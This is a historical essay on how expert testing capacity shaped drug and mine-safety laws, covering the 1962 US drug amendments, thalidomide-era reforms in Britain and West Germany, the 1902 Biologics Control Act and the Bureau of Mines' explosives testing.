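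Carpenter explains the clause differently, arguing in *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, that the agency's reviewers had been judging effectiveness for years before Congress required it. According to Reason's summary of the book, the FDA came to ask whether a drug's benefits at a given dose outweighed its harms, and increasingly preferred large controlled studies to doctors' testimonials. Opponents complained that the law mentioned only safety and that effectiveness was for doctors and patients to judge. On this account, the amendments gave the FDA explicit authority to do what it was already doing.

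The practice made medical sense, because nobody can say how much risk is acceptable without knowing what the patient stands to gain, and one more sedative offers a patient little. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market. George Larrick, the FDA commissioner at the time of the amendments, testified in 1964 that under a dictionary definition of safety the agency would have had to ban insulin.

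Larrick's testimony offers only limited support for Carpenter. He gave it after the law had passed, when he had reason to present the change as modest, and the policy he described covered only lifesaving drugs. Seidman adds that the FDA could not demand evidence of effectiveness before 1962, and that much of the evidence it accepted, even on safety, amounted to testimonials. Kelsey's refusal to accept anecdotes may therefore have been stricter than the agency's normal practice.

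The fate of older drugs is a better test. The amendments extended the effectiveness requirement to products that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency's staff could not check thousands of products themselves, so in 1966 the FDA turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up panels of outside experts. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Some of these may have worked, because products without good studies were also judged ineffective. But it is hard to believe that earlier reviewers had checked effectiveness consistently if almost a third of the products they approved could not meet the later standard.

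Peltzman found evidence on the other side in a guide to drugs that the American Medical Association published in 1971. He counted only drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold before. By his deliberately harsh reading, 16 of the 80 introduced in 1960–62 were ineffective, unproven or poorer value than an alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 introduced in 1964–70. So even before the law, the guide's experts had no serious complaint about four in five of these drugs.

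The two results can both be true because new chemicals were a minority of new products. Most of the others combined existing drugs in one pill, and the guide criticized these combinations extensively. Carpenter's account therefore seems to hold fairly well for the important new medicines that reviewers watched most closely, and much less well for the far more numerous minor products, for which the 1962 law changed what companies had to prove.

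### Carrying out the law

Drug applications grew much longer. Seidman quotes figures from an official at the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. These were very different drugs, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that applications were getting longer before the new rules could have had much effect. This again fits Carpenter's view that standards were already rising.

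FDA staff had to read all this. A statistical consultant told Seidman that none of the trials he examined for the FDA would pass if the agency applied the highest standards, so reviewers had to decide how much imperfection to accept. The FDA increasingly brought in committees of outside experts to help. One official said openly that this was also a way of spreading the responsibility.

Congress gave the reviewers a strong reason to be cautious. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find any hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that attacked approvals had become too frequent to count. People who would have benefited from a drug that never appeared usually do not know it, so they cannot testify before a committee as patients injured by a bad drug can.

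### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure that hidden loss. He started with the number of drugs that companies introduced each year.

| Yearly average | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

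The drop in new chemicals after 1962 is striking, but something other than the law could have caused it. Peltzman therefore estimated how many companies would have introduced under the old rules. He assumed that the industry wants a certain stock of drugs on the market, and that this stock depends on recent prescription sales and on spending on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they already have. In the data for 1948–62 they closed about two-thirds of it, so the model can be written as:

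new chemicals in a year = 0.67 × (stock wanted − existing stock)

This simple model accounted for 80 per cent of the variation before the law, including nearly all of a fall from 63 new chemicals in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. When Peltzman projected it forward, it predicted about 41 new chemicals a year. Companies introduced about 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

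That last step is open to question, because the model uses only fifteen years of data and the thalidomide scare itself could have made companies and doctors more careful. Britain is a useful comparison because thalidomide had done far more damage there. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new chemicals as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If fear had been the main cause, Britain should have seen at least as large a fall. The comparison suggests that the law cut the number of new chemicals by roughly half, somewhat less than the model implies. Peltzman argues that the comparison understates the effect because British firms also developed drugs for the American market.

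Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have given up disappointing drugs as they gained experience. He found little sign of this. New chemicals from 1960–62 held 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch, while their relative prices fell slightly. Hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose their drugs, bought fewer of these products at first but had largely caught up by the fourth year.

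He then estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. He put the waste on ineffective new chemicals at only $0.4 million in their first year on sale. He estimated the law's net cost to consumers at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He warned that these figures were orders of magnitude, and the article left out any gains in safety.

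### The replies

Senator Gaylord Nelson held five days of hearings in early 1973, where his subcommittee's staff hoped to refute this kind of criticism. According to Seidman, the FDA pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, a decline Peltzman's model had already taken into account. The agency also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. This could have been a strong reply, since losing only trivial products would do patients little harm. But the FDA decided which drugs were important, and Peltzman later said that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a statistically significant change.

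Nelson's best argument was against Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's value. Steady sales do not show that a drug works if doctors prescribe badly, and Nelson named a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman's hospital data partly answer this objection, but hospital doctors read much the same advertising as other doctors. His estimate of waste is therefore less reliable than his estimate of how far the supply of new drugs fell.

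The senator also challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said that he was not a pharmacologist and that many of the losses were drugs nobody had developed. Within a few years, practolol's British maker withdrew the drug from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

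William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, had more success with the FDA because he discussed particular medicines. He compared the drugs available in the two countries between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by being cautious. Seidman contrasts Peltzman, who wanted to repeal the amendments, with Wardell, who would have kept drug regulation but relied more on monitoring drugs after they went on sale.

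In 1974 Richard Crout, head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, withdrew the agency's earlier claims that American patients were missing nothing. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs had distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough medicines. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Its managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970. Wardell testified in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly, although Congress had not changed the effectiveness requirement. At least part of the delay therefore came from how the FDA staffed and ran its reviews.

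## Thalidomide in Britain and West Germany, which did not review new drugs

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, under the name Contergan, and in Britain a year later. Neither country required a public body to examine the evidence for a new medicine before patients took it. According to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021), the drug harmed about 5,000 West German children, many of whom died young, and at least 10,000 children worldwide. The British toll is less certain, but hundreds of affected children survived. The United States, with more than three times the population of either country, had only ten known cases from tablets given out there.

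Neither Britain nor West Germany reviewed new drugs, so review cannot explain why West Germany suffered more. Differences in how companies sold thalidomide may explain part of the gap. According to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*, the drug was sold over the counter in West Germany, under the name Contergan, while in Britain doctors prescribed it.

Kirk, in her history of the Contergan case, attributes the American escape to a stricter law, a central agency and a careful reviewer. That is convincing for 1960, when Frances Kelsey received the American application, but thalidomide had first gone on sale three years earlier, in West Germany. A German reviewer in 1957 would not have had the report of nerve damage that alarmed Kelsey, and few companies then tested drugs on pregnant animals. The reviewer might have demanded better data, as Kelsey did at first,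 or might have approved the drug. So the difference in harm between the two countries probably overstates how much review alone would have prevented in West Germany.

Public agencies also did little to find the cause. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked the drug to the birth defects in November 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew it that month. Kirk finds that German authorities and medical journals had reacted too timidly. An agency that routinely collected doctors' reports of side effects might have noticed the pattern sooner.

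### The Dunlop Committee

British officials had been quietly discussing drug law before the disaster, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* reports that officials in the early 1950s worried about what the new National Health Service was spending on medicines but avoided cost controls that might upset a successful export business.

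Thalidomide made the lack of safeguards a public issue in Britain, although the country never held a public inquiry into the drug. Social Audit quotes Richard Crossman, the opposition's health spokesman, as saying in 1963 that Parliament and the public "suddenly woke up" to the fact that companies could sell drugs without satisfying any independent body. By then, ministers had asked a group of experts under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead what to do. The majority recommended a voluntary system. Two members, including the MP Sir Hugh Linstead, called instead for a comprehensive change in the law.

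In April 1963, ministers told Parliament that they accepted the voluntary scheme and would continue to prepare legislation, but that drug safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963). They appointed the Edinburgh physician Sir Derrick Dunlop to head the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which started work at the beginning of 1964, just over two years after thalidomide left the British market.

Before trying a new drug on patients, a company submitted its toxicity tests to the committee, which judged whether they were adequate. Before putting the drug on general sale, the company submitted the results of its clinical trials for review. Once the drug was in use, doctors reported adverse reactions to the committee on yellow cards. Three sub-committees helped. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* describes the members as unpaid practising physicians, supported by a small but very experienced full-time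 staff of doctors and pharmacists. The committee's testing capacity consisted mainly of people who could read a company's evidence and see what was missing, much like the FDA's reviewers.

The committee's decisions had no legal force, but manufacturers agreed to submit their new products and accept the result. The Spectator reported that they had kept to this agreement ever since, and the committee said in its report for 1965 that its lack of powers had not hampered it. The Spectator had much less reason to praise the arrangement than ministers and the committee, who were judging their own work.

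The American Medical Association's voluntary review in the 1930s had worked much less well, since Massengill could ignore it and sell the elixir nationwide. The whole industry had agreed to the British scheme, and the prospect of a law backed it. The Spectator (1970) thought companies plainly understood that the government would have to legislate if they defied the committee. The National Health Service also paid for most prescriptions, which gave companies another reason to stay on good terms with ministers. Voluntary review can evidently work when refusing it would hurt companies, but the British experience is little evidence of what they would do if they did not expect a law.

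### The Medicines Act 1968

Kenneth Robinson, the Minister of Health, brought the Medicines Bill before the House of Commons in early 1968, and it became law that October. Hansard's *Medicines Bill* records his explanation that a company would need a clinical trial certificate before testing a new drug on patients and a product licence before selling it. Ministers would formally decide, but they would have to consult an expert committee before refusing a licence on grounds of safety, quality or effectiveness.

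If the committee was inclined to advise against a licence, it had to tell the company and hear its case. The company then had 28 days to take the dispute to a new Medicines Commission. Ministers could not refuse a drug because of its price, and they were not meant to ask whether it worked better than its competitors. They had to weigh its benefits against its side effects, so they might license a dangerous drug for a serious disease but refuse a safer one for a trivial ailment.

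The certificate and the licence match the two points at which the Dunlop Committee had been examining drugs since 1964. This is fairly good evidence that the voluntary scheme shaped the law. However, the Cohen group had proposed the two checks before the committee existed, and the American law of 1962 also controlled both trials and sales. The committee added four years of practice. Robinson said that this had shown the need for a flexible system and that a bill introduced four years earlier "would have been a less good Bill". He had been the responsible minister for most of those years, so he had an interest in presenting the delay as useful. Still, the committee had welcomed his promise to keep the law flexible, and the bill left a good deal to expert judgment.

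Some of the same people stayed involved too. Hansard (1969) records that Crossman, by then the minister in charge, named Dunlop as the first chairman of the Medicines Commission. A new Committee on Safety of Medicines took over the old committee's work.

Dunlop had less influence on other parts of the Act. The Act required advertising to be consistent with the product licence, which served an aim of the Sainsbury Committee, a separate inquiry into the drug industry's dealings with the health service. The committee had wanted the Medicines Commission to regulate advertising independently, but the government kept that power with ministers, who answered to Parliament.

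The voluntary scheme probably also delayed the Act. When an MP asked in April 1966 when the Dunlop Committee would get stronger powers, Robinson replied that he would introduce legislation "when Parliamentary time permits" and that a voluntary scheme was meanwhile operating with full cooperation (Hansard, 1966). Without the scheme, he would have found it harder to give that answer. But the committee did not want to remain voluntary, and it added some pressure for a statute by asking, in its report for 1965, for the arrangements to be made permanent by law.

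The committee reviewed the safety of new drugs throughout the delay, so British patients did not have to wait for the Act to get that protection. Any harm came from waiting for what the Act added: a formal test of effectiveness, licences for manufacturers and wholesalers, and control over what companies told doctors. Britain might have had these measures two or three years earlier if ministers had had no quick alternative to a statute after thalidomide. In return, it got safety review about seven years before licensing began in 1971. That was probably a good exchange, although it would have been a poor one if ministers had let the bill lapse once the alarm had faded.

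Some critics later thought the voluntary committee had done the job better. Hartley and Maynard (1982) studied the costs of the Act, found that it delayed clinical trials, and discussed a return to a voluntary scheme. Their publisher, the Office of Health Economics, had close links with the drug industry, but the complaint had some substance, since the government had already begun to exempt suitable trials from the certificate. An official review, *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), also warned against unnecessary delay, but concluded that the Act had "stood the test of time well".

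### West Germany's law of 1961 and its replacement

West Germany passed its first national medicines law in May 1961, and the law came into force that August, less than four months before Grünenthal withdrew Contergan. Kirk shows that the disaster did not produce the law, although many people later assumed it had. Officials had finished a first draft in 1956, and the government had sent its bill to parliament in 1958.

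The law required companies to register their medicines with the Federal Health Office. Officials checked that the paperwork was complete but did not judge whether a drug was safe or effective. Parliament amended the law in 1964 to require companies to submit reports of their tests on new substances, but registration remained a check of paperwork, and the office had no duty to assess the reports.

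Much of the remaining responsibility lay with the medical profession. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn contrast the American reliance on a federal agency with the West German system, which gave doctors' self-governing associations authority over medicines. They also describe the West German government as friendly to what was then the world's second-largest drug industry. After the Contergan trial ended in 1970, the German Medical Association announced that it would not be responsible for verifying companies' claims about their drugs, so neither the profession nor the federal office was checking them.

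West Germany spent 21 million marks on a study that followed 14,800 women and their children from 1964 to 1973, partly to find out which drugs damaged a fetus. But the analysis left out women who kept taking prescription drugs during pregnancy and women with existing gynaecological illnesses, who together accounted for 59 per cent of the pregnancies. The final report devoted six of its 355 pages to medication. The study identified no new drug that caused birth defects and produced almost nothing a regulator could use.

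In June 1971 the federal health minister took a more useful step and issued a guideline on how companies should test medicines. The government's reform bill of January 1975, printed as Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts* (1975), described this guideline as the forerunner of the official testing standards it proposed. The bill also adopted the test rules that the Paul Ehrlich Institute, a government laboratory, already used for serums and vaccines. These are clear cases of earlier technical work going into a statute, although officials wrote the guideline ten years after the disaster.

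The bill required companies to prove a medicine's quality, effectiveness and safety before selling it. Parliament passed the reform in August 1976, and it took effect in January 1978. The government estimated that the Federal Health Office would need 216 posts for this work, but the office had only 78. The government planned to recruit 59 scientists and 79 technical and administrative staff, most of them between 1976 and 1978, at a running cost of 5.5 million marks a year. The research study had cost nearly four times that annual sum, so money alone can hardly explain why West Germany waited so long to hire reviewers.

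The courts also contributed to the content of the law. The criminal trial of Grünenthal employees had largely concerned whether thalidomide caused the injuries. The 1961 law's ban on harmful medicines could be read as requiring strict scientific proof of cause, which the government thought could hardly ever be supplied. The new bill banned any medicine that scientists had well-founded reason to suspect of unacceptable harm. It also proposed an industry-financed fund to compensate people injured by a medicine when nobody could prove fault. Both changes drew on what happened after Contergan, and lawmakers did not need a testing agency to devise them.

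Several things probably held up the reform. Parliament had just finished a law after years of work, and it would have been awkward to admit at once that the law was inadequate. The industry was powerful, and the trial did not end until 1970. A 1965 European directive required member countries to authorize medicines before sale, but further European rules were still under negotiation when the government wrote its bill, and the government tried to anticipate them. The bill also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, which would administer much of the law.

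### How much capacity explains

| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public review of new drugs in 1961 | For safety, since 1938 | None | None |
| Review of new drugs after the crisis | Continued | Voluntary from 1964, by law from 1971 | By law from 1978 |
| Law requiring approval for safety and effectiveness | October 1962 | October 1968 | August 1976 |
| Time from the German withdrawal to that law | Under 11 months | Nearly 7 years | Nearly 15 years |

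The United States had the least harm and acted first, while West Germany had the most and acted last, which is evidence against the idea that public outrage alone determines when a law passes. But the table overstates the American advantage. Congress was amending an existing system and already had Senator Kefauver's bill, whereas Britain and West Germany had to create licensing from almost nothing. The nearest American equivalent to that task is the 1938 Act, which took five years of campaigning.

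Britain and West Germany are easier to compare, because they were similar in size and neither reviewed new drugs when thalidomide harmed their children. Britain had a committee of expert reviewers at work within about two years, and it passed a statute eight years before West Germany did. The committee deserves some credit for that lead, since it gave ministers a tested procedure and asked them to write it into law. But before the committee existed, ministers had already said they would legislate. A greater willingness to regulate could explain both the committee and the statute. Britain also had a national health service that gave the government more influence over drug companies, and it had no recent drug law to defend.

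Testing capacity seems to have affected when patients got protection more than it affected what the final laws required. West Germany never had a Dunlop Committee, but its 1976 law required much the same proof as the British one, partly because it could copy European rules. A country without its own experts can copy a good law, but it still has to find people to carry it out.

Both countries postponed most of that work for older medicines. Britain gave existing products "licences of right" and began reviewing their safety and effectiveness in 1975, after another European directive. The review took until 1990. According to Haufe's *Arzneimittelgesetz*, West Germany treated medicines already on the market as approved on 1 January 1978 if their makers notified the authorities within six months.

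Hormone pregnancy tests were among these older products. These pills or injections, sold as Primodos in Britain and Duogynon in West Germany, showed whether a woman was pregnant. In 1967 the British paediatrician Isabel Gal warned in the journal *Nature* that they might cause birth defects, a link that researchers still dispute. By then laboratories could test for pregnancy without giving a woman any drug, so even a modest suspicion was a strong reason to stop using the hormone tests. Norway banned their use in 1973. Britain did so only in 1978, despite having had expert reviewers since 1964, and in West Germany the manufacturer kept Duogynon on sale until 1981.

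## Two government laboratories without legal powers: biological medicines and coal mines

The United States began licensing the makers of vaccines and antitoxins in 1902, thirty-six years before it required safety data for other new drugs. The Hygienic Laboratory, a small federal laboratory in Washington, inspected the makers and tested their products. Before 1902 it had no legal power over what anyone sold. In 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines, which tested explosives and equipment for coal mines but could not make mine owners use them.

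The Hygienic Laboratory got its mandate within a year of the deaths that prompted it. The Bureau did not get the right to enter a coal mine without the owner's consent until 1941, and no law punished every breach of the safety rules until 1969. Both laboratories were good at their work, so the quality of that work can't explain most of the difference.

### The tetanus deaths of 1901

By 1901 doctors were treating diphtheria, which killed many children, with an antitoxin made in horses. The producer injected a horse with increasing doses of diphtheria toxin over weeks or months, drew several litres of its blood, and bottled the serum that separated from the clot. A laboratory measured the serum's strength by mixing it with toxin and injecting the mixture into guinea pigs.

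The St. Louis health department made its own antitoxin cheaply. Coleman (2016), in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, describes a part-time bacteriologist, helped by a janitor, who kept the horses on the grounds of the poorhouse. One horse developed tetanus a few days after a bleeding. The older stock had run out, so the department labelled the serum from that bleeding with the date of an earlier one and sent it out without the guinea pig test. Thirteen children died. According to Junod, in *Biologics Centennial*, city officials found the cause themselves by tracing the serum to the horse, Jim.

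That same autumn, about eighty people in Camden, New Jersey, developed tetanus after smallpox vaccination, and eleven died. Almost all the vaccine came from one company, H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia. The city's board of health could not find a contaminated sample and blamed dirt that got into the wound when the scab came off. Many doctors still suspected the vaccine because nobody had seen so many cases in earlier years. Parents became afraid of these medicines, and in Chicago diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November 1901 as families refused antitoxin.

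The Hygienic Laboratory showed that the problem went beyond carelessness in one city, though it did not solve either case. Its director, Milton Rosenau, tested smallpox vaccine from several manufacturers and told the New York Academy of Medicine in February 1902 that he had found "immense numbers of bacteria". He concluded that the government should control production.

### A laboratory on one floor

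Joseph Kinyoun set up the laboratory on Staten Island in 1887 to diagnose infections among passengers on incoming ships (Greenwald and Harden, 1987, *Intramural Contributions, 1887-1987*). It belonged to the Marine Hospital Service, later renamed the Public Health Service, and from 1891 it occupied the top floor of the Service's headquarters on Capitol Hill (National Library of Medicine, *Biomedical Research*). All its professional staff were physicians until 1902, when a separate law let it hire other scientists to run new divisions of chemistry, pharmacology and zoology (Office of NIH History).

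The laboratory was small, but its staff knew antitoxin well. Kinyoun learned to make it in Europe in 1894, and the laboratory was supplying the Service's own hospitals by early 1895. The Service also gave technical help to cities and companies that wanted to start production, so it had taught part of the industry it would later inspect.

Kinyoun had also called for independent testing almost seven years before the deaths. *The Diphtheria Cure*, a March 1895 note in a medical journal, summarizes his report on a Prussian plan to test all serum for purity and strength before anyone could use it. He expected worthless imitations to appear in the United States and wanted "disinterested parties" to test what companies sold.

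In March 1901, before either outbreak, Congress gave the laboratory $35,000 for a new building, which the laboratory occupied in 1904. When the crisis came, the government had a method for measuring antitoxin and people who could judge a vaccine, but no inspectors, no official standard of strength and very little room.

### The origins of the Biologics Control Act

Senator John Spooner of Wisconsin introduced the bill on 4 April 1902, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July. Congress held no hearings, floor debate or recorded vote. The Act banned interstate sales of any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" unless the maker held a federal licence, renewed each year. Labels had to carry the licence number and an expiry date, and could not contain false statements.

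Historians disagree about who was behind the law. Junod writes that the Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed it and that Congress did not consult the Public Health Service. Coleman thinks the large manufacturers wanted it and that the Service secretly helped them.

Coleman's case rests on the bill's unusual path through Congress. Spooner was one of four senators who largely controlled the Senate and disliked regulating business. The four held up the Food and Drugs Act until 1906. Although the biologics bill concerned national commerce, it went to the committee on the District of Columbia. That committee's chairman, James McMillan of Michigan, had earlier lobbied for Parke-Davis, a Detroit company that made vaccines and antitoxins. A few weeks after the bill passed, Parke-Davis told the Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us".

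The Medical Society also seems less independent than it first looks. One of the two doctors who steered its endorsement had volunteered in the Hygienic Laboratory. The Society's statement discussed St. Louis, where the city itself had made the bad serum, but left out Camden, where a company was suspected.

This evidence is all circumstantial, and Coleman says that somebody purged the Service's papers on the bill from the archives. But the Service's annual report for 1902 partly settles the matter. It records that the Society's representatives came for advice, "which was freely given", and that nobody submitted the bill to the Service for comment. So Junod is right that Congress never formally consulted the Service, but the Service's officials still had a chance to influence the bill. It seems almost certain that the manufacturers at least accepted the law, because this Congress would hardly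 have rushed through a bill they opposed.

The companies had good reason to want federal licensing. Biological medicines had started in public laboratories, and New York City was still making them. Mulford had gone to court several times to stop governments from competing with it. After the deaths, doctors and officials debated whether governments should regulate the companies or take over production, and Massachusetts was moving towards making its own smallpox vaccine. A federal licence offered companies a way to calm parents and stay in business. Larger firms may also have seen it as a way to get rid of smaller ones.

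The Service clearly influenced the wording of the American Act in at least one place. In January 1902 it published translations of European laws on these products. The French law covered "attenuated viruses, therapeutic serums, modified toxins, and analogous products", and the Act used nearly the same list. But an official compiled the translations after the deaths, and anyone who could read French could have done the same.

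The laboratory's skills probably mattered more because they made licensing credible. A licence would reassure people only if inspectors could tell a clean plant from a dirty one. New York City's health department had similar expertise, but a city could not license companies across the country. Without a federal laboratory, more states might well have followed Massachusetts and made the products themselves.

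### What the laboratory built on a short law

The Act provided for licences and inspections but left out most of what a regulator needs. The FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) dates the first regulations to 21 August 1903. Inspectors visited ten plants in the first round and recommended refusing licences to four. Two of these fixed their faults and passed a second inspection, and several other producers closed rather than be inspected.

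The regulations also required the Service to buy licensed products on the open market and test them. A company with a bad result had fifteen days to correct the problem before it risked losing its licence.

Congress had not directly specified how strong an antitoxin should be. Manufacturers and the main pharmacists' association asked for a standard, and in April 1905 the laboratory began sending out a reference antitoxin so that every company could measure its product against the same sample. The committee that revised the US Pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards, voted 17 to 2 to include the laboratory's standard, according to USP's *1902 Biologics Control Act*. Progress after that was slow. By 1917 there were standards for diphtheria and tetanus antitoxin and a tentative one for typhoid vaccine.

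The government also introduced manufacturing rules gradually. In 1906 it ordered companies to test every batch of smallpox vaccine for contamination, and in 1909 it issued broader rules after a Treasury lawyer decided that the Act implied the power to make them.

The most demanding rule began as a request. During the First World War, officials worried that German agents might poison medicines, and the laboratory's director, George McCoy, considered what more it could test. He singled out three serums, though his reason was that companies could not make them as well as the Rockefeller Institute, which had developed them. In December 1917 the Service asked manufacturers to send in samples of every batch and hold the rest until the laboratory cleared it. They complied, although McCoy doubted that the Service had the legal power to require this.

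By 1932 this system, known as lot release, covered all licensed biologics. In 1945 the Service's lawyers concluded that it was illegal, and the rule disappeared from the regulations. The Service continued lot release without a rule until 1960, when a more senior lawyer approved a new one. In 1954 the Service made 1,831 lot-release decisions, almost two-thirds of which drew on its own tests.

These duties competed with the laboratory's research. McCoy told manufacturers in 1921, "We would very much like to discontinue it entirely", though he admitted that two of the serums had been in a poor state before batch testing. In 1928 he opposed testing the Navy's insulin because it would take staff from more important investigations. A mandate gave the laboratory a permanent workload that a voluntary body could have refused.

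The Service at first believed the Act did not let it refuse a product for being useless, so it read the Act narrowly to avoid putting a government licence number on worthless medicines. *History of Federal Regulation*, an account hostile to the FDA, describes the Act as requiring approval for "every biological drug", which makes the early system sound much broader than it was.

Coleman credits the Act with greatly reducing contamination. Before it, infected vaccination wounds often left people unable to work for days or weeks. Afterwards, such sore arms became unusual. Much of the evidence comes from the laboratory's own directors, who had an interest in reporting success, but a plant cleaning up after failing an inspection is fairly direct evidence that the law had an effect.

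In 1914 the Service asked Congress to fill the gaps by adding criminal penalties for selling dangerous products and giving it clear authority to set standards. The manufacturers' association opposed the bill, partly because it wrongly believed the bill would let the Service reject ineffective medicines. The companies eventually dropped their objections and the House passed the bill in December 1916, but the Senate never took it up. The Service had far more expertise in 1914 than in 1902, but there was no crisis and no industry that wanted the law.

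### Testing explosives at Pittsburgh

Coal mining killed more than 3,200 people in the United States in 1907. On 6 December an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362, and less than two weeks later another killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania. The states were responsible for mine safety, and the federal government had no inspectors in their coal mines.

It responded by setting up a laboratory. In 1908 the US Geological Survey took over part of an old arsenal in Pittsburgh and built a station to test explosives. Hall, Snelling and Howell (1912) report in *Bulletin 15 Investigations Of Explosives Used In Coal Mines* that the station opened on 3 December 1908 and that foreign experts had checked its equipment and methods. European countries already had such stations, and Britain had required approved explosives in its more dangerous coal mines since the late 1890s. The Americans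 could therefore borrow a working test, as they had borrowed the wording of the Biologics Control Act.

Miners used explosives to break coal from the seam. Black powder, the cheapest, burned with a long, hot flame that could ignite methane or coal dust in the air. The station reproduced this danger in a gallery, a long steel tube that stood in for a mine tunnel. Staff filled it with gas and air, or laid coal dust along shelves on both sides, and fired the explosive into it from a steel mortar. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Modern Developments in Methods of Testing Explosives* (1910) describes how they ground the dust from lump coal just before each test. They could also dampen the air to measure how well moisture kept an explosion from spreading.

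An explosive that passed this and other tests became "permissible". According to CDC's *History of the Mining Program*, its flame had to be cool and short enough to be considered safe in a mine with flammable air, and at the start no American explosive or mining equipment had such an approval.

Before the station opened, it sent manufacturers a statement of its requirements, and a number of them submitted products, according to *Bulletin 10 The Use Of Permissible Explosives*. Hall and Howell (1913) report in *Bulletin 66 Tests of Permissible Explosives* that by March 1913 the station had received 106 applications covering 209 explosives, and that 97 were on the permissible list. Fewer than half of the submitted explosives were on the list, so it was evidently selective.

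Congress turned this work into a permanent agency on 1 July 1910. The law required the new Bureau of Mines to make "diligent investigation of the methods of mining", especially as they affected miners' safety, but denied its staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines in the states. The Hygienic Laboratory had also lacked regulatory powers, but only because no law had granted them.

### What voluntary approval achieved

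Explosives makers had a commercial reason to seek approval, because they could advertise it to mine owners worried about explosions. The Bureau later extended the system to electric motors, miners' lamps and other equipment. Some states wrote the federal lists into their own rules, which made approval compulsory there without a change in federal law.

But an explosive was permissible only when used within limits, such as a maximum charge for each shot, and the Bureau could not enter a mine to check how it was used. Many mines also kept using black powder because it was cheap and tended to break coal into large lumps, which sold for more than the small pieces other explosives produced. Miners often bought their own powder and were paid by the ton, so both they and the owners could lose money by switching.

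Use of permissible explosives still grew after the station opened. It peaked in 1918 and dipped the next year as coal production fell. Deaths from explosives in soft-coal mines declined over roughly the same period. This is consistent with the safer explosives working but does not prove it, because states were also tightening their mining laws and new workers' compensation systems made deaths more expensive for owners.

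The longer record has the same problem. Nearly four in every thousand coal miners died at work in 1910, and about 2.6 per thousand in 1940. By then machines had changed the work, and many miners worked fewer days a year. Falling roof and coal also killed far more miners than explosions did, so even perfect use of permissible explosives would have prevented only a minority of deaths. The Bureau probably saved a substantial number of lives, but these figures cannot show how many.

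### The coal laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969

Congress added powers in stages, each time after explosions had killed large numbers of miners.

| Year of law | Disasters before it | What the federal government gained | Bureau approvals made compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Monongah and Darr, 1907: 601 deaths | A bureau for research and testing | None |
| 1941 | Bartley, Willow Grove and Sonman, 1940: 226 deaths | The right to enter and inspect coal mines | None |
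| 1952 | Orient No. 2, Illinois, 1951: 119 deaths | Annual inspections of larger underground mines, and orders to leave dangerous areas | Some, chiefly in gassy mines |
| 1969 | Farmington, West Virginia, 1968: 78 deaths | Four inspections a year underground, and fines for every violation | Permissible explosives and electrical equipment in underground coal mines, with time to comply |

Under the 1941 law, federal inspectors could enter a mine and publish what they found wrong, but they could not order anyone to fix it. The weakness became obvious in March 1947, when an explosion at the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois killed 111 men. Federal inspectors had already reported dangerous conditions there, including too much coal dust. Congress reacted by asking mine owners and states to report how far they were following a federal safety code, again without penalties for ignoring it.

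The 1952 law finally gave inspectors some enforcement power, but it exempted mines with fewer than fifteen workers underground. It targeted major disasters and left the everyday accidents that caused most mining deaths to the states. President Truman signed it but complained that it fell short of what he had asked for. An owner could face a penalty for defying an order to withdraw miners, but not just for breaking a safety rule. Mines classed as free of gas could also keep using electrical equipment that had never passed the Bureau's tests.

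The 1969 law ended that distinction. By then the Bureau and its predecessor had been approving explosives for sixty years, so Congress could require a permissible explosive without defining one. Mainiero and Verakis, in *A Century of Bureau of Mines/NIOSH Explosives Research*, trace the present federal regulations on explosives and blasting back to this early work. According to CDC, some of the original tests are still in use. This is strong evidence that voluntary testing can supply the content of a later mandate.

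The tests explain only part of the 1969 law. Its limit on breathable coal dust, which causes black lung disease, drew heavily on British studies of miners' lungs. Miners in West Virginia had gone on strike over the disease earlier that year. The union and the strikers did more than the Bureau to force Congress to address the subject.

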